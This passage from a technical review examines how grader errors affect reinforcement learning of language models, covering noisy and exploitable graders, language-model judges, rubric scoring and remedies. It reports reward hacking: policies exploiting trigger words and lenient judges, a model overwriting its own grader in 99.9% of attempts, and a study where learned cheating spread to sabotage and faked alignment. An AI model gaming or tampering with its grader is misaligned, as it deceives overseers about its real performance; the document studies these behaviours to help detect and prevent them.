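where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J decides whether p falls or rises. For any positive J, p eventually falls to zero, and random errors only slow it down. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

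| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The grader with a J of 0.7 preserved almost three quarters of the improvement. When the grader's J was only slightly below 0, the model lost nearly all its ability. Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse. Every run stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slower runs would have caught up.

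The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested on science have a J of roughly 0.35 to 0.58, and false negatives account for almost all of the shortfall from 1. If their errors were random, a developer could make up for them with two or three times as much training.

### How far the random-error model holds

Plesner and colleagues used an unusually mild kind of noise, inverting all the rewards in a group together. This reverses the sign of each response's advantage but keeps its size. If it happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one, or 60% of it at q = 0.2. Errors in the rewards of individual responses instead scramble the ranking within a group. At an error rate of 10%, the model's best score was 89.1% when rewards were inverted for whole groups, 86.4% when they were inverted for individual responses and 85.4% when individual test results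 were inverted, compared with 90.0% without errors.

The paper's evidence for tolerance is also less precise than its title suggests. The test set had only 90 problems, and at the 20% error rate the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. At error rates of 40% and above, scores dropped substantially.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a different group inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, leaving a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the same group inverted 30% of the rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its training.

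The usual penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model also changes the prediction. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the policy then settles where the penalty balances the weakened reward, and more training can't close the remaining gap. In one set of experiments with such a penalty, a fixed amount of training and no cap on individual updates, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

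Plesner and colleagues also ran a small test in science. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Its score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards inverted in 30% of the groups. The difference is less than one question, but each setting was run only once. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the errors scientific graders make in practice, such as misreading units, could not occur.

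### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A grader's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if the probability also depends on some other feature of the question or response, such as a unit or a phrase. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, because no such feature predicts them.

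Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer to such a sum, so they could start with a perfect grader and add one fault at a time. Both models got about 20% of the sums right before training.

| Fault added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
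| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The fault most relevant to science is the loose tolerance. Within about 50 steps, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass. Most groups then contained only rewarded responses, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, and progress stalled. A physics grader with a 10% tolerance could have the same effect if a crude estimate usually lands within 10% of the right value, because training would not push the policy to learn the full calculation.

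A tighter tolerance isn't always enough. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with a model that had already been trained to follow instructions and often came close to the right answer. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%. Most scientific questions need a wider tolerance than that to allow for rounding. Question writers can reduce the risk by choosing inputs for which the obvious shortcut gives a clearly different value.

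The two trigger words did different amounts of damage because each came with its own habits. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. With "python", it began to write something that looked like code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^* \mid \text{the response contains } t\big]$$

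A* is the advantage a perfect grader would give a response, and C is the average of A* over responses that contain the trigger. If C is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

They then trained models with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if C was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rarer phrases with a negative C usually died out before they did harm. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same C, at −0.13 and −0.14, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Training ended at 2% accuracy with "reason step by" as the trigger and at 89% with "let me verify". A developer who measured only the grader's error rate before training could not have predicted such different outcomes.

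In the same experiments, systematic false negatives mostly did little lasting harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. Similarly, a checker that fails to convert joules would probably teach a policy to answer in electronvolts. A checker does more damage if it rejects every possible form of an answer, as it might for a whole class of chemical structures, because the policy then learns nothing about those questions.

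### Wrong answer keys and weak tests

Artificial faults are easy to study, but developers also need to know how errors in real training sets affect models. Earlier researchers had used a collection of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an answer key and found that training on it did surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

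The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these problems than when trained with correct answer keys. Its average loss over five tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. "Destructive" is a fair description of the largest losses, but a model trained with a few wrong keys in every hundred would lose much less.

The J model helps explain why a wrong answer key is harmful. The grader rejects every correct answer to that question, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J equals −ρ⁺, which can't be positive. J is most negative when the policy often makes the same mistake as the key. Even so, a policy trained entirely on wrong keys did not collapse. It did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Perhaps a mistake learned on one problem spreads to others less easily than a general habit does.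 Keys made of random whole numbers did more damage, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model, although the J model predicts almost no change in that case.

Natural errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang examined 600 problems that require writing a database query and had to correct 62% of the reference queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set. Some science collections could have the same problem because language models wrote many of their answer keys. A similar model would probably make the same errors, so a policy can easily match them.

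Weak tests were less harmful. MBPP, the set of basic Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the extra tests. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance and ran each version five times.

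The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, where the extra tests graded both versions, the gap was only 0.20 points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75. The gap was this small even though the weak tests had rewarded wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% were actually wrong.

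The share of rewards that went to wrong programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The wrong programs varied widely and showed no sign of a common trick. The weak tests seem to have rewarded errors the model already made, without giving it a shortcut that worked across problems. Small models from two other families gave similar results. All of these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for a few hundred steps. A stronger model trained for longer might find a shortcut that these missed.

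### Graders that are language models

A judge's errors are more likely to be exploitable because one kind of wording can earn undeserved reward on many questions. Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, the policy's true score later fell while the rewards from the grader kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones.

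Gupta and Joshi report more extreme outcomes. In one study, 94% of a policy's responses shrank to the same meaningless phrase. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses that the judge accepted. In a comparison of several judges, training with those that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

The J model won't reveal this danger if a developer measures the error rates only once. On MATH-500, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. That value suggests the errors would only slow learning. But if the policy finds a type of wrong response that the grader always accepts, ρ⁺ rises towards 1 and J falls towards −ρ⁻. Once J is negative, a grader that was useful at first rewards wrong responses more than correct ones.

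Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on its ability and partly on how often it can earn legitimate rewards. In experiments where the policy could overwrite its own grader, it was most likely to succeed in doing so when legitimate rewards were scarce. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Difficult research tasks also offer few legitimate rewards, so developers of scientific environments have particular reason to make the grading files inaccessible to the agent.

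### Remedies and their costs

False negatives are the easiest errors to fix. TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Its developers audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Its developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers, so anyone training with TinyV should check its verdicts during training for signs that the policy is exploiting it.

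A developer who knows the two error rates can also correct the rewards mathematically. Rearranging the formula for the expected reward gives

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}$$

For the grader with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.14 and a rejected one about −0.29. Correct responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the developer has to apply the correction afterwards. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the random variation in the rewards.

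A simpler version needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model. When the grader had an artificial fault that made it reject certain formats, this version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang tried it on their incorrect answer keys, and it failed even when they supplied the true error rates. The method assumes that grading errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and an incorrect key violates that assumption.

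The direct remedy for wrong answer keys and weak tests is to repair them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts closely predicted which problems would produce false rewards, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards. Better tests made the training reward more accurate but barely improved the model. Correcting the database queries took far more human work but improved accuracy much more, so a developer with a limited budget for expert time should probably check answer keys first.

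Developers can also make a judge harder to exploit by training it on examples of its mistakes. In the study with five collapses out of ten, this training prevented all the collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found responses that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

Another option is to use a trusted grader for some of the training. When Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect grader every tenth step, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. To prevent collapse, they had to use the perfect grader every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger alongside its correct work. In science, a trusted verdict may require an experiment. Using laboratory tests for a tenth of the updates in the last stage of ether0's training would require about 133,000 measurements.

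### Checks that can reject an answer but not confirm it

Many scientific checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. An energy formula with units of momentum must be wrong, but one with the right units may still be off by a factor of two. A proposed reaction that creates or destroys atoms is impossible, but a balanced one may never happen. If GRPO uses such a check as its reward, it reinforces every answer that passes, including the wrong ones.

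Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose learning only from a checker's rejections. They found that some common checks are more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. On TACO, a set of difficult programming problems, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 64.5% of those that passed. When a 4-billion-parameter model looked for errors in its own olympiad solutions, 95.8% of its rejections were right, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong solutions.

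Their method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and gives no direct reward to the others. The push weakens once a response has become less likely than it was under the reference copy of the model. Each group also has a weight of

$$\omega = \frac{c}{G}$$

where c is the number of responses that passed and G is the group size. If 4 of 16 responses pass, the 12 rejections count at a quarter of full strength. If none pass, the group counts for nothing, because the rejections then say what to avoid but give no hint of anything better.

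Xu and colleagues scored each model by the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five tests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. But GRPO did better on single attempts at the programming test CodeContests, where it raised accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO raised it only to 26.9%. NOPO is therefore better suited to work in which someone can test many candidates, such as proposing molecules for screening, than to questions that need one reliable answer.

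The experiments covered programming, logic and mathematics, so extending the method to unit or conservation checks is promising but has no direct evidence behind it. The method depends on its rejections being almost always right, so these checks would have to respect the conventions of each field. For example, particle physicists often set the speed of light to 1 and give masses in units of energy, and a strict unit check would reject their correct answers.

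### How grader exploitation can spread to other misconduct

A model that learns to exploit its grader may develop worse problems than low accuracy. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself.

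After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in that setting. With the third, the model still cheated, but its misconduct no longer spread to other tasks. This suggests that cheating is more likely to lead to wider misconduct when the model learns to do it against its instructions.

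In later work, Zhang points out that the wrong programs rewarded by weak tests look like honest attempts, without the cheating that seems to drive the wider misconduct. Zhang's experiment did not test for such misconduct, but on this view a loose tolerance or a wrong answer key is less dangerous than an environment where an agent can fake its data or edit the grader. This difference may not last, because a policy that starts with honest errors could learn to make them deliberately.

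Cheating can also pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained six models to imitate worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance levelled off rather than collapsing. Many science models start by imitating solutions from larger models, so developers need to check those solutions for faked results as well as wrong answers. Zhang also cites an experiment where a better reward cut the rate of cheating to 3% but left the ability to cheat in place, so good behaviour under a new grader doesn't prove that a model has unlearned the old exploit.

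### An experiment to settle the dispute in science

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. It is hard to draw general conclusions from Qwen models because some of them improve on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards. Few of the models trained in these studies have more than 32 billion parameters.

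A better experiment would use several thousand open-answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with reference answers checked by specialists. Researchers would train the same models on the same questions with different graders. The baseline would be the most accurate grader they could build. Other runs would use an ordinary rule-based checker, a judge, or answer keys written by a language model. A further run would add random errors to the accurate grader at the rule-based checker's ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. Comparing this run with the rule-based checker's run would separate the effect of the errors' structure from the effect of their rate.

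The researchers would need several model families, repeated runs, and training long enough for slow learners to catch up. They would also need to measure both error rates on the policy's own responses throughout training, since those rates change as the policy learns. The held-out test would have to be much larger than GPQA-Diamond. If two models each score about 60%, it takes about 4,800 questions for a two-point difference to equal two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions.

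If the models trained with ordinary graders eventually matched the baseline, developers could compensate for grader error in science mainly by using more computing time. If those models stalled or declined while their training rewards kept rising, developers would do better to spend money on graders and answer keys than on more training.

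## Does a higher rubric score mean a better scientific answer?

A rubric score can rise in two ways without the answers getting better. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or a response may meet every criterion and still be worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A more accurate judge would reduce the undeserved credit but wouldn't fill gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems on medical and science questions. Three of the six researchers on this Scale AI study had also worked on Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with rubric rewards. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using machine-generated rubrics from the large RubricHub collection. In each field, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and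 colleagues had also used, and another with a stronger, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded responses against the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training, so a gap between its scores and the training judge's may mean that the training judge scored the policy too highly.

### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

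Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of science criteria and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, on 75.8%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were too generous. In 19.8% of all its science verdicts, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 4.4% it rejected one that the panel credited. These are shares of all verdicts, so they can't go into the formula for J, which uses the chance that a judge gives credit when the response doesn't deserve it.

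To follow the errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test questions every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, N_k is 1 if the judge has newly credited it, and U_k is 1 if all three panel members reject it. A criterion that splits the panel therefore does not count as exploited. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects six of them, the rate is 60%.

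| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In science, nearly two thirds of the new credit from the weak judge was undeserved at the first measurement. The policy had barely begun to train, so that share probably reflects the judge's ordinary leniency. The share's later rise could mean that the policy was earning more undeserved credit or that it was making fewer real improvements. Real improvement did stop, judging by the panel's scores, which rose from 30.2% to 35.7% by step 250 and were 35.3% at step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept climbing.

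Using a larger policy did not solve the problem, since in medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, showed the same divergence. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9% and stayed near that level. The study has no comparable outside test for science.

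Language models sorted all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. Three kinds of failure were about equally common:

| What the judge did | Share of cases | Invented science example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion requires that a catalyst speeds up a reaction and leaves its equilibrium unchanged. The response mentions only the speed. |
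| Credited something the response never stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the reason for running a reaction under nitrogen. The response recommends nitrogen but gives no reason. |
| Accepted a related idea in place of the right one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the group velocity of a wave packet. The response gives the phase velocity. |

The judges made these mistakes even though they were instructed to give credit only when a response met every part of a criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

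All of these figures are measured against the panel, which is also fallible. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. In science, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.1 and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored 74.5. By the experts' standard, the stronger judge was about as accurate as the panel members, so some of the 19–28% of new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. It is clearer that the weak judge was less accurate. But the experts had graded responses from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades responses from a policy that has adapted to a judge.

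### Noticing exploitation during training

Developers use weak judges because training needs so many verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Even occasional checks with three frontier models become expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself.

They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same policy found those responses with and without the rubric in view:

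$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, and the policy finds each token about 26% less likely when it can't see the rubric. The gap closes towards zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in front of it. If the policy is learning tricks that only fool the judge, the gap stops closing or widens again.

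Responses written by a model that can see the rubric make a good target because the panel scores them much higher. Even the untrained model scored 65% in science when it could see the rubric and 30% when it couldn't, partly because many criteria state the facts a response needs to include. In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's scores rose until the end of the run or nearly the end, so they gave no reason to stop earlier.

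Stopping at the right moment made only a modest difference. In the weak-judge medical runs, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points from the best panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when relying on the training judge. The gap also can't reveal a missing criterion, because its target is a response that follows the same rubric.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge to study how to detect reward hacking. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its response had a certain feature. The feature was a particular choice of words, a blessing, praise for its own answer or a rigid format. Because the team recorded the score and the bonus separately, it could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

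The policy began exploiting the planted flaw in six of eight runs, at points ranging from step 68 to step 478. It did so sooner when good responses already tended to have the feature that the flaw rewarded. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1%, down from 42.8% before training. Training without a planted flaw raised the score to 47.4%.

The team also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus, and it searches for features that become more common in high-scoring responses during training. Across the six runs, its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six. The comparison covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure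 how often the agent raises false alarms. The prompts were about health and following instructions, and self-praise is much easier to notice than an incomplete explanation of a chemical mechanism.

### What rubrics leave out

A better judge did not make the medical answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the original model with those from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, on 500 medical questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When it judged without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Its ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

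| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because the rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. Of the 12,956 criteria, those that require a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and prohibition criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add those to almost any medical answer.

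The same imbalance could mislead a judge in science. Suppose a rubric on why a reaction favours one product has eight equally weighted criteria, each for one correct point. A response that makes six of the points and no mistakes scores 0.75, while one that makes all eight but adds three false claims scores 1. Each criterion checks only for its own point, so false claims elsewhere in the response don't lower the score.

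*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from RubricHub's science collection for a question about the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 qualify, so the answer is one half. One of the rubric's 16 criteria requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. A correct two-sentence answer would miss the points for that criterion, while a longer answer could earn them without adding anything a reader needs.

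Adding criteria for faults is difficult because there are far more ways to be wrong than a rubric can list, and the pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the medical responses. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a question, it made more claims, including more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and the team did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

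In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 22.5% of the weight goes to checking for faults. The same trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 points on RubricHub questions. A better-balanced rubric might give a fairer picture of quality, but the comparison is indirect and the questions also differed.

### Whether the reversal holds in science

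The evidence that answers get worse is weaker in science than in medicine. When GPT-5.4 rated the responses without rubrics, training with the stronger judge lowered overall quality by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science. The trained policy was still judged slightly worse than the original model in science, winning 37.6% of the comparisons.

For the medical comparison, that judge was also instructed to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a response listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. Many scientists would agree, but a judge with other instructions might have given more credit for the extra material.

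*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on rubrics and had two other judges compare responses from before and after training, without rubrics. In medicine, both judges preferred the original model. In science, they disagreed. Out of 300 comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model 262 times and the original 3 times, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model 15 times and the original 151 times. At least one of these judges must be a poor guide to the quality of scientific answers, but the comparison doesn't show which.

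Tests with an answer key don't depend on a judge's preferences. In the same study, rubric training in science raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. A multiple-choice test can't detect padding or false claims in a long explanation, but these scores give no sign that the policies became worse at science.

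Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and their science policies had 7 billion parameters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its training three times and found the medical reversal each time, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance. In science, there is a good case against using weak judges, but the evidence does not yet show that training with a strong judge makes answers worse.

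### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the explanation for the medical reversal. It attributes much of the reversal to adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier points. The researchers scored each medical policy on coverage, using HealthBench's criteria for the individual conversation, and on appropriateness, using a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Ordinary rubric training raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's coverage from 26.6% to 32.1% but cut its appropriateness from 54.1% to 26.0%. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria.

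The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A language model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause naming something that would make that part of the response unacceptable. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids the failure.

Suppose a group contains four criteria, each with a weight of 1. If the points are simply added, meeting any one criterion always earns 1 point. If the group is scored all-or-nothing, meeting that criterion earns 4 points when the response also meets the other three, and nothing otherwise. If the policy has a 50% chance of meeting each of the other three, meeting the remaining one adds 4 × 0.5³, or 0.5 points on average. At 90%, it adds about 2.9. Group scoring therefore rewards the policy less for scattered facts and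 more for finishing a part of the task.

| Medical training, 4-billion-parameter policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| Criteria added up | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Criteria added up, responses 42% shorter | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7% | 34.9% |
| ProRubric | 36.8% | 35.0% |

Shortening the responses hardly helped, but grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The single overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, did as well as ProRubric and needed much less preparation. All of these policies still performed far below the untrained model. The way the criteria are combined therefore explains part of the reversal, and the rest could be because the rubrics omit important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues believe.

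The team also trained policies on about 18,000 science questions. On these questions, the study's measure of appropriateness fell by 11.2 points with ordinary addition. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while grouping the original criteria or giving one overall mark recovered at most 3.2. Science criteria often require substantial steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, and the researchers think a long list of such criteria overloads the judge unless a model rewrites the list first. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model to the ProRubric policy in 59.7% of the science pairs it decided, compared with 90.3% when the policy was trained with ordinary addition. GPQA-Diamond scores were about the same with either method.

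Grouping criteria has a drawback in training. When the team put all the medical criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses had identical rewards within the set, which gave GRPO no training signal. Grouping could also make partial matches more common, since the judge has to check several requirements at once.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the addition but change which criteria count. At each training step, they remove a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward, using the same selection for every response to a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time. For a response that is ahead of its group's average by δ_k on criterion k, removing each criterion with probability f gives its total lead a variance of

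$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two responses are both 0.8 points ahead, the first because of a single criterion and the second by 0.2 on each of four. If half of the criteria are removed at random, the variance of the lead is 0.16 for the first response and 0.04 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from a response that relies on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as a proven mechanism.

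One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It tested the models trained on science rubrics with 368 questions from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions with rubrics drawn from survey articles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses. The table gives the average scores between training steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | All criteria | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
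|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout improved every science score, but scores still fell, though more slowly, as training continued. The largest policy peaked near step 200, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with dropout removing half of the criteria. By step 600, it had fallen to about 46% without dropout and 53% with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have helped more than adding dropout and continuing to train. By the end of that run, every science response reached the length limit, and GPT-4o-mini marked 89.5% of the test criteria as met, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 46.0%.

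Some criteria ask for nearly the same thing, so a trick can still earn points after one is removed. The team therefore removed similar criteria together, which raised the science scores by another 1.5 to 2.2 points. Most of these results come from a single training run. The method also can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. ResearchQA's rubrics mainly reward coverage, so the test would not show whether the longer answers contained more errors.

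### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before training a policy on it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question was whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The answer had to be a single probability, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant that the drug had no effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response explaining that the evidence supports no number scored 36.

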